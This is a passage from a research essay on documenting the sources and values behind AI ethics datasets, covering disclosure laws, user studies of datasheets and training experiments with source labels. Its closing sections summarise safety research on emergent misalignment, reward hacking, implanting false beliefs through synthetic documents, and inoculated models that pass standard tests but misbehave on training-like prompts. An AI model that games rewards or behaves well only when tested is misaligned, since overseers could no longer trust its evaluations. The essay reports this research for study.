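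| Why the developer chose the data | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Purpose of the web crawlers only | To help its systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| The compilers' values | Not required | Not required | None |

Neither law requires a source for each record or a statement of the compilers' values. The European summary is mainly meant to help people exercise their rights under laws such as those on copyright and data protection.

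Most ethics datasets are small enough that developers would not have to describe them individually. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If the Norm Bank's 1.7 million records averaged 20 tokens each, they would total 34 million tokens, less than 0.0004% of that amount. A developer could cover them in the general description of smaller public datasets. But a small addition can change a model's values, as Minder and colleagues' moral reflections did.

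Moral material could also fall under broader categories. OpenAI lists "safety" among the purposes for which it generates synthetic data, and separately reports that its staff and vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks. Dilemmas with model-written verdicts would fit under synthetic data, and those with verdicts from paid experts would fit under staff and vendor data, but a reader can't tell whether the training data contained either. Because the summary also applies to later releases of GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show what OpenAI added between versions.

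### How much companies have disclosed

Compliance with the European rule started slowly. By March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). In August, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, the AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing. The lab has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, but still reports vague and incomplete answers.

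On the form, companies are supposed to list the most relevant domain names that their crawlers visited, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named specific sites. This is the lab's most important finding for ethics data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, lists only kinds of site, such as research repositories and "community and general-interest sites". An auditor can't tell from these summaries whether a model was trained on "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum used to build several ethics datasets.

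Naming Common Crawl only partly identifies the training data, because the archive grows over time and OpenAI doesn't state which releases it used or which pages it kept after filtering. An auditor could find a forum post in the archive and still not know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on it.

The first Californian summaries were similarly general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes those from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking details of particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on them.

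*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports a similar finding from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, training data remained among the least transparent subjects, especially how companies acquire it and its properties. The index awards points for particular disclosures. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the same index, Google earned the point for web crawling by publishing its crawler's name and explaining how websites can opt out, without having to name any site it had crawled.

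### Reasons for choosing data

Orr argues that more detailed lists wouldn't be enough. Knowing what a dataset contains explains little about why its makers included it, and people need the reasons before they can contest a choice. He gives the example of companies that don't disclose how their web crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Earlier research has shown that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr also argues that makers usually write documentation afterwards and turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides where they could have decided differently.

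This objection applies to ethics data. A complete list of the Norm Bank's sources would show how much it relies on Reddit, but not whether its developers considered and rejected court judgements, religious teachings or interviews. A log of rejected material would partly answer the objection, as would dated records of each edit, because compilers make those records as they work. Listing the sources still matters, because readers can't dispute the reasons for using a forum unless they know the compilers used it.

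Developers can also easily give a reason that explains nothing. California already requires them to describe how their data serves the system's purpose. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says its datasets further the company's mission to create models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". That reason, like OpenAI's about understanding language and the world, would suit almost any dataset. It would be more useful to ask compilers about a specific decision, such as why they used a particular advice forum and what alternatives they considered.

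Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the California law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company also objects that the law takes its property without compensation, is too vague, and forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

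California's lawyers answer that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. They regard the summaries as product facts that help people compare systems and judge where biases may come from. AI researchers who support the state add that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means a model has already seen the test questions in training. A model trained on ETHICS, for example, could score well on the ETHICS test without judging unfamiliar cases any better.

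The trade-secret argument is stronger against Orr's demand than against the present law, since a rival could learn more from a company's reasons for choosing data than from a list of broad sources. The argument seems weaker for ethics data than for most other kinds, because a competitor would gain little from learning which scriptures or forums a company had used, while users have a clear interest in knowing whose morality a model learned. A company might answer that its model's character is part of what it sells. In that case, it could show the full records to an auditor in confidence, although other outsiders would have to trust the auditor's conclusions.

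The case is still undecided. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law during the lawsuit because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now, but the legal research group LawAI expects the court's reasoning to influence how judges treat other AI transparency laws. A law that required compilers to publish their moral or religious commitments would probably be harder to defend than AB 2013, because those commitments are personal beliefs rather than facts about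 a product.

### Answers that are present but doubtful

A survey would record an answer as present even if it was wrong or incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, from a period of 17 years, as material it had used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The list may turn out to be accurate, but the judge had to consider how plausible it was, and a count of completed fields doesn't measure plausibility.

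OpenAI's two summaries give different dates for the start of data collection. In its California summary, the company states that it started in about 2018. In its European summary, the collection period for crawled data begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. Both dates could be correct if the earlier one refers to pages someone else had archived, but neither summary explains the difference. An auditor can find the discrepancy only by reading the two together, because each summary gives a date where one is expected.

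Tyler Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a chatbot appears to have written all of Anthropic's Californian summary. His evidence includes its many headings and bulleted lists with bold labels. If he is right, the summary is an example of the unreflective documentation that worried Gebru and colleagues. But style is weak evidence of authorship, and a generated summary can be accurate.

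Regulators may not catch such problems themselves. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the training content behind the summaries, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a scientific panel. Someone who complains therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. The European form helps by asking for the names of a company's crawlers. The owner of an advice forum can look for those names in the forum's visitor logs to find out whether a crawler collected its pages, though not whether the company used them in training.

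## Studies of people who use dataset documentation

Even complete documentation helps an audit only if its readers find problems they would otherwise miss. Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, includes the most direct test of this, a randomised experiment with 23 people who work with machine learning or are training to. The experiment used photographs of faces, so its results apply to ethics datasets only by analogy.

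### An experiment with a flawed set of photographs

Boyd gave every participant the same imaginary request from a national chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted a model to detect faces in its shops, and then one to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants also received 171 photographs, described as a sample of a larger dataset. They had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, thinking aloud as they worked.

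Boyd planted four ethical problems in the task. Face recognition often works worse for some groups than for others. The people in the photographs might not want a company to use their pictures, and shoppers might not want the cameras to identify them. The shops might also treat people as criminals before they had done anything. To make the first problem visible, Boyd chose the photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people.

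Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd acknowledged in it that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white. Boyd also wrote that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication, but didn't call this an ethical issue. The datasheet didn't mention the other two problems, which came from the chain's plans rather than the data. Afterwards Boyd interviewed all the participants, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

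| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

In the datasheet group, seven participants raised an issue unprompted. Four of them raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The other three did so while looking at the photographs or the chain's request, as did all four in the group without a datasheet. The participant who never raised an issue was the only one who had a datasheet and didn't read it.

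The recordings show how particular answers helped participants. One participant read that the photographs came from the website Photobucket and reasoned that "whatever the demographics are for Photobucket, that's what I can expect in here". The participant used the name of a source to predict a slant in the data, which is the closest the experiment comes to testing source traceability. A reader who learned that a moral claim came from "Am I the Asshole" could likewise predict a slant from who uses that forum.

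Another participant joked through most of the datasheet and dismissed many of its answers as irrelevant to the task. The participant then read the answer "no" to the question of whether anyone had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". An honest "no" can therefore be useful to a reader, so compilers have a reason to keep a question in a datasheet even when they have nothing to report.

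The datasheet's existence also reassured one participant before they had read much of it, because it suggested that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". They still read it critically, and spent longer than anyone else working through the ethical issues. But a more hurried reader might have felt reassured and read no further, and a compiler who wanted to discourage questions could exploit this with a long, uninformative document.

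### How much the experiment can show

The difference between the groups, 64% against 33%, is large, but the groups were small. The following calculation is not Boyd's. Suppose that the datasheet made no difference, so that the same 11 of the 23 people would have raised an issue unprompted in either group. There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 people out of 23 for the datasheet group, and 297,926 of them produce a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction:

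p = 297,926 ÷ 1,352,078 ≈ 0.22

Chance alone would produce such a result in about one experiment in five. The counts are compatible with a true effect from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 59. A researcher would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one Boyd observed.

The dissertation's abstract goes further than the counts, stating that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier as well as more often. This is true in the sense that more of them spoke up before the interview. But Boyd left out the exact times because it was often unclear when a participant had first recognised a problem. Some mentioned a troubling use of face recognition without objecting to it, and their concern became clear only later. Boyd classified these remarks while watching recordings of the participants' screens,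 and so could see who had a datasheet.

The study's timing may also have reduced the datasheet's effect. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news. This probably made participants in both groups quicker to think of racial bias. The datasheet might have helped more with a problem that was getting less attention.

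A direct question about ethics was more effective than the datasheet at getting people to name an ethical issue. Neutral questions, such as what the model would be useful for, had already roughly halved the gap between the groups, to 8 of the 11 people with a datasheet and 7 of the 12 without one. By the end of the interview, after Boyd had asked about ethics, 10 of the 11 with a datasheet and all 12 without one had named an issue. Boyd suggests that some people without a datasheet may have noticed problems while they worked but not mentioned them because they didn't think such matters were part of the task.

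This limits what an auditor can learn from the experiment, because auditors look for problems without being reminded. They need facts to judge those problems, and the evidence that datasheets help with this is more encouraging, though less exact. Participants with datasheets did most of their thinking about ethical issues with the datasheet open, and used it to check where the photographs came from and what permission people had given. The four people who proposed replacing the dataset all had a datasheet. However, Boyd chose this comparison afterwards from many possible ones, and one person without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project.

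Participants who agreed that the photographs were unbalanced disagreed about what a balanced set would look like. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from every group, and one wanted it to match the population of criminals. Ethics datasets raise the same difficulty. Records can show that most of a dataset's claims come from American internet users, but they can't show whether a fair dataset would match the world's population, match the model's users, or give each moral tradition equal representation.

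The experiment also covered only the first of an auditor's three questions, what is in the data. Participants never trained or tested a model, so the results don't show whether a datasheet helps people predict or explain what a model has learned.

### What happens when busy people write the answers

Boyd wrote the datasheet carefully and filled in every part that mattered for the experiment. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied the people who would normally have to write datasheets. They interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company, asked them to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again. None of the datasets was an ethics dataset, and most were for internal use only.

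The researchers analysed 11 completed datasheets, and only one had detailed answers throughout. Its author spent five to six hours on it, much of that noting where the company already kept the information. The other authors took between half an hour and three hours. Many answered only the first part of each question. For example, one wrote only "Yes" when asked whether and how older versions of a dataset would remain available.

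Datasheets are supposed to make the people who write them think about the harm that data can do, but most participants didn't see this purpose. Heger and colleagues had to prompt them, some more than once, before they connected the questions with responsible AI, the company's term for building systems that are fair, safe and open to scrutiny. Participants mainly wanted to record whether company policy allowed people to use a dataset. They gave much less attention to whether anyone should use it and what might go wrong. Five answered with some version of "no" when asked if there were tasks for which the dataset was unsuitable.

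One practitioner resisted these questions on the grounds that people can abuse any data, so speculating about harm was pointless, and another said that they could not predict the future. These objections have some force when a company collects usage statistics that many teams will later use for different purposes. They are weaker for an ethics dataset, whose compilers can easily foresee that a developer might use it to teach a model right and wrong. Compilers of ethics data are also less likely to overlook the moral side of their work, but they could still fail to see that their own views are relevant, just as these practitioners failed to see the relevance of questions they had just answered.

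Participants also often lacked information about steps that other people had carried out, such as collecting the data they trained models on or labelling the data they had collected. They tended to leave such answers blank or write that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. People who merge ethics datasets face the same difficulty, as Jiang and colleagues did with the Norm Bank. If each person recorded their own step when they did it, nobody would have to reconstruct a colleague's work later.

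Inside a company, readers can make up for a poor document by talking to its author. One participant said most people glance at the team's documentation page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, point out that this is much harder when the data or model comes from another organisation. Outside auditors are usually in that position, so they depend more on the written record than these practitioners' colleagues do.

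The main obstacle was a lack of incentive. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. Running into missing documentation could motivate people to write their own. One team had started keeping notes on where its data came from after somebody built a model on a dataset whose origins nobody had recorded, which left useful data unusable. Some participants also said the exercise had made them think critically about their other datasets.

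Heger and colleagues warn that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once in a 15-page document, long after the teams had made their decisions, although *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends adapting the questions and answering them as work proceeds. The exercise was also voluntary and unpaid, and people might write better answers if their employer required the work and gave them time for it. The study does show that a standard set of questions doesn't guarantee informative answers. This matters for Boyd's experiment too, because participants would have had little to react to if the datasheet had consisted of one-line answers.

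Three of the inventors of datasheets had links to these studies. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote the interview study, and Hal Daumé III sat on Boyd's dissertation committee. These links probably make the interview findings more credible, since they are mostly unfavourable to datasheets. Boyd's more favourable result would be worth repeating by people with no such connection.

### How little testing documentation tools have had

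Researchers have proposed many formats besides datasheets but tested few of them. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 formats for documenting data, models and whole AI systems, and found that only eight came with evidence from people who had used them. For most of the others, researchers had only filled in an example to show that the format could be used. Winecoff and Bogen also reviewed separate studies of documentation in use, including Boyd's, and found limited evidence that documentation leads to better decisions about AI.

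Winecoff and Bogen interpret Boyd's experiment cautiously. They say documentation can prompt people to think about ethics, but people often recognise the same concerns without it when someone asks them. Participants struggled to turn a concern into a plan of action whether or not they had documentation. Winecoff and Bogen see more promise in documentation that people write together, and cite one study in which it helped teams think about concepts such as gender before labelling data. Annotators of moral claims face a similar task when they have to agree on what counts as harm or betrayal.

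Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reached similar conclusions about documentation for datasets alone. Of the 59 publications in their 2026 review, 51 proposed a tool, which could be anything from a list of questions to a program that writes the documentation, and the other eight were studies of tools in practice. Thirty of the 51 proposals didn't mention involving the people who would use the tool or have a stake in it. The other 21 did, but only ten included any consultation with them, and only two described incorporating their feedback into the design.

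The tools' designers expected documentation to help in three main ways: some thought it would make dataset makers reflect, some thought it would let readers scrutinise the data, and others wanted it to repair gaps in existing records. A review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the original proposals offered little or no evidence for any of these effects. Proposals for tools meant to make scrutiny easier didn't show that readers analysed a dataset faster or better with them. The review names Boyd's study and the data cards of Pushkarna and colleagues as exceptions, because both examined whether documentation prompts reflection. Boyd's study is a weaker exception than it may appear, because chance could easily explain the difference between its groups.

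Some of the untested tools may work well. The review also covers only English-language publications found by early 2025, so it leaves out whatever companies have learned privately about their own tools. But the lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that a more detailed format will automatically be more useful.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop designing new tools for now and study what prevents organisations from using the existing ones. They think most tools place too much work on individuals, who need access to company records and must make ethical judgements they are often not trained to make. This criticism also applies to source records and bias declarations for ethics datasets. A compiler who has to find opposing sources for every claim, on top of their other work, may enter whichever sources are easiest to find. The project would need to pay for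 the compiler's time and appoint someone to check the results.

Software does some of this work in 26 of the 51 tools, and such automation has become more common in recent years. The review warns that automation can move the work to somebody else instead of removing it. For instance, if a language model fills in the source of each moral claim, the person checking those sources may not have chosen the claims or know why they were included.

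### Newer studies of readers

Several experiments have tested how people respond to information about a model's training data. Anik and Bunt have run a series of them, all with explanations written for users of AI systems. The first, *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), tested explanations of the data behind four systems. Anik's summary, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, reports that trust rose when an explanation showed balanced, well-documented data, and fell when it revealed unbalanced groups or high error rates. Of the 27 participants, 21 said the explanations helped them assess fairness at least to some extent.

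It's a good sign that trust rose in some cases and fell in others, because a document that only increased trust would be closer to advertising. But people's belief that an explanation helped them is weak evidence that it did. *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024) reports a study closer to an auditor's work, in which 39 people criticised an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate their criticisms were and what they emphasised. Datasheets use questions and answers, so designers should compare that format with others before assuming it suits auditors. Because everyone received an explanation, the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's criticisms.

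*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports a study of 32 people in which fuller explanations increased participants' trust and their sense that they understood the system. Participants preferred the fuller explanations even though they took more mental effort. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), by the same researchers, warns that explanations can score well on the usual measures while giving people an inflated sense of understanding. A full source record for every moral claim carries this risk, since a reader may take exact references as proof that the selection was fair.

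In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), people used documentation to analyse figures on Wikipedia's readership, but again there was no comparison group without it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tested whether researchers who read a dataset could guess the behaviour it would produce in a model, which is a different skill from using documentation. None of these studies tested an ethics dataset or gave readers a source for each claim, and a short search found no other trial that did.

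Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give four groups the same 100 claims about eating animals. One group would see only the claims, one would also see the sources, one would also see the compilers' bias declarations, and one would see all three. The researchers would plant faults, such as a paraphrase that reverses Bentham's view and a selection that leaves out most of the passages permitting meat-eating. Auditors already know that they are looking for faults, so the researchers would tell every reader at the start to look for them. The trial would need 40 readers per group, or 160 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a between-group difference as large as the one in Boyd's experiment.

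The researchers should count the sound claims that readers wrongly reject as well as the faults they find. Otherwise a bias declaration could look helpful only because it made readers suspicious of everything, as industry funding made doctors suspicious of rigorous drug trials. Readers with sources would probably catch more false paraphrases, because they could compare each paraphrase with the original passage. It is harder to guess whether they would detect the slanted selection, since every source they looked up would be genuine.

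## Training experiments with source and reliability labels

When compilers store a source or a bias declaration in its own field, it can't affect what a model learns unless developers include that field when they turn the records into training text. The same is true of a datasheet, though it can still help the people who read it.

A model trained with the labels might learn to name the source of a claim, so an auditor could ask the model for it. The model might also learn to treat the claim as one person's view instead of adopting it. Researchers have tested both ideas, but with facts, computer code and writing styles instead of moral claims, so their results apply to ethics datasets only by analogy.

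### Teaching a model to cite its training data

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, taught a small model to name the document it had learned a fact from. They used invented biographies, so the model couldn't already know the facts. The method has four steps:

1. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the people's surnames. A document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin became "bro-goo-aus-joh".
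2. They inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued the model's pretraining on the result, so that it learned to predict an identifier like any other text.
3. They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents. Each example answer gave the fact and then the identifier.
4. They tested the model on questions about the other half. It had seen these documents with their identifiers but had never practised citing them.

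When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of source was right for 47.3% of those answers. It therefore got both right about 42% of the time. Software restricted the model to existing identifiers, so these figures don't show how often it would otherwise have invented one.

The model cited documents poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues think the model linked the identifier to the whole document and couldn't recall it from a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this but made the training text about 80% longer. Placing it once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Records in an ethics dataset may avoid this problem, since many contain only one claim.

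Khalifa and colleagues also found that the model's citations improved only when it was trained on several versions of each document, with the sentences shuffled and the identifier unchanged. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

Real documents were much harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia, scientific papers, ordinary web pages and invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each passage barely worked, except for Wikipedia, where the title is often the name of the subject. Repeating the title after each fact didn't solve the problem either.

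Training worked better with extra text in which another model restated the facts as questions and answers. Some questions named a document and asked what was in it. Others asked for an answer that combined several documents and cited each one. The table shows what share of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct.

| Documents | Title added at the end | With the extra questions and answers |
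|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Training for longer on the original text worked less well than adding the extra questions and answers. On the invented documents, longer training raised the share of whole documents that the model could match to their titles from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy when citing a source for its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the extra questions and answers, the model scored 95% on the first task and 54% on the second.

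The extra text was about seven times as long as the original documents. That would be expensive for a whole pretraining collection but not for an ethics dataset. The Commonsense Norm Bank, for example, would grow from an estimated 34 million tokens to only about 270 million. Checking the new text would be the greater difficulty, because a model would write most of it and any restatement could misstate what Bentham or a scripture meant.

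Even the better method gets about two in three citations wrong on real documents, so an auditor would have to look up every source the model cited. The tests also measure only whether the cited document supports the answer or is the one the question came from, not whether training on it caused the answer. Investigating the cause requires methods such as influence functions and text matching. This distinction matters more for moral claims than for invented biographies, because Khalifa and colleagues put each biographical fact in exactly one document, whereas thousands of documents say that stealing is wrong. A model could correctly cite any of them even if others shaped its answer.

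### Web addresses in pretraining text

Developers can also label text without asking the model to cite anything. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model read the name but was not trained to predict it. They removed the names for the last 10% of pretraining, because a model that had always seen them did much worse without them.

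A model with 1.6 billion parameters learned faster this way. After training on 160 billion tokens, it averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after 160 billion tokens and 56.7% after 240 billion. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, but they found gains with models of four sizes and with three collections of text.

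Naming a website in the prompt also changed the finished model's behaviour. On one common-sense test, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com could also improve scores, presumably because their words suggested what kind of text would follow.

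The gain in learning speed didn't depend on what the names meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average score was again 56.7%. The labels apparently helped just by showing which documents came from the same website. An ethics dataset could therefore label its compilers with code numbers, which would protect their privacy, and the model might still learn to tell their records apart. But a code number contains no information about a compiler's views, so the model would have to infer those views from the records.

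Later studies found limits to the method. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but labels for quality and topic brought no noticeable gain. Gao and colleagues had found topic labels about as useful as addresses, but their labels were more specific, such as "technology leader biography". *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels could make a model worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they helped with longer prompts. Many moral questions are short, and users rarely mention a source, so labels could hurt a model's performance on these questions unless the developer removes them for the last part of training.

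None of these studies measured moral views, but the steering result suggests a test for auditors. They could prefix the same moral question with the name of each source in an ethics dataset and compare the model's answers with the records. Tests with an obscure commentator's name or a compiler's code number would give better evidence that the model had learned from the dataset. A model may have learned the views of a well-known source, such as Bentham, from other training text.

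### Learning which sources to rely on

A model might also learn more from some labels than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with random strings that stood for two sources. They gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. One source always identified the person correctly, and the other was always wrong. The training data also contained questions and answers about each made-up name, such as what xyz did for a living (queen), that showed which source was right.

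The researchers then trained the model on new identifications from both sources, this time without questions and answers. All the new identifications were correct, but the model made more use of those from the source that had been reliable before. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and stronger in larger models.

The model could also rely too much on a label. In one version, the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95% of the time. The reliable source's errors influenced the model more than the unreliable source's correct statements did.

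Krasheninnikov and colleagues also report a result they can't explain. When asked directly who a made-up name stood for, the model did better on identifications from a source it had never seen before than on those from the reliable source. The difference disappeared when they combined the two rounds of training. They used only artificial data, and the effect depended on word order, so it may not appear in ordinary training.

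A source's existing reputation seems to matter less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of model-written documents that presented false claims as fact. In one experiment, they rewrote the documents to credit well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice of source made almost no difference to how strongly the model adopted the claims. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

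*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when models read conflicting texts in a prompt, they clearly preferred information from more credible sources. A model can therefore recognise a credible source and still not give it more weight in training. In the experiment with made-up names, the training data showed which source was reliable, whereas the rewritten documents contained no such evidence.

This is a serious problem for ethics datasets because no answer key shows which moral source is right. The model can learn only which source agrees with the rest of its training text, so a source could look unreliable just because it dissents. If most of the text accepts eating meat, the model might learn less from Jain claims about animals, no matter how carefully the compilers sourced them. This is an inference from the experiment with made-up names, and none of these studies tested it on moral claims.

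*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which a model had more trouble filtering out falsehoods that agreed with one another than varied errors. A slanted ethics dataset is consistent in the same way. The model can learn one compiler's steady preference as a pattern, whereas careless mistakes by many annotators may partly cancel out.

### Text marked as false

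A bias declaration is a reason for readers to be careful with a claim. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would respond to a much stronger warning. They began every document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarised the claims and identified the untrue parts.

The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model did understand the warnings, because it easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

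One change that did work was turning the documents into conversations between a user and an assistant, each beginning with an instruction that the facts were false but that the model "must pretend" they were true. After this training, the model no longer treated the claims as true when the instruction was absent. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a plain document.

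A bias declaration such as "the compiler is vegetarian" is much milder than a warning that a text is false, because it doesn't imply that the claim is wrong. If models absorb plausible claims despite an explicit warning, they will probably absorb them despite a declaration. Models are likely to respond to moral claims on which reasonable people disagree as they do to the plausible factual claims, and they might respond to a claim that torture is harmless fun as they do to the absurd ones, but neither prediction has been tested.

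Models also have trouble discounting a source in their prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. None of the models could consistently keep the unreliable source's content out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with the answer of a predictor that was supposedly right 0% of the time. Both models tested became more likely to choose that answer, although a careful reader would avoid it.

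### Inoculation prompting

The instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training text, then use the model without that instruction. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training is less likely to make it part of the model's normal behaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

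The method also works on less visible traits. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in general. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the model still learned to write insecure code. Training on eccentric but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made the model misbehave, and the same sentence reduced that too. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the fault had no such effect.

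Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Training changes a model most when the text differs from what it predicted. If the instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish, the model learns little more about Spanish from the examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warnings used by Slocum and colleagues included summaries that should also have made the false claims less surprising, yet the model still absorbed the plausible ones.

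Another of their experiments is relevant to how compilers word a bias declaration. The researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. Results were weaker for a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals. A compiler's name might therefore work as a label if the model had already learned what that compiler thinks. For a model that hadn't, "chosen by a vegetarian" is more likely to work than "chosen by Compiler A", which would mean nothing to it.

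Developers can estimate in advance whether an instruction will work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions worked better if they brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions fail to bring out the behaviour, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests. Few models would refuse to answer as a vegetarian, so refusals may be less of a problem for ordinary moral disagreements.

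The explanation also has to be part of the training examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Instructions that presented the hacking as acceptable kept it from leading to wider misbehaviour. Another model, taught through separate documents that the hacking was acceptable, accepted the idea and even defended it in debate, but its hacking still led to wider misbehaviour. By analogy, adding an ethics dataset's datasheet to the training text as a separate document would probably not reduce the effect of the records it describes.

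#### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation makes a trait less likely to appear, but the trait can return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could behave well on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled their training. According to the paper, good test results can therefore create "a false sense of security", since it is hard to predict which prompts will trigger the misbehavior.

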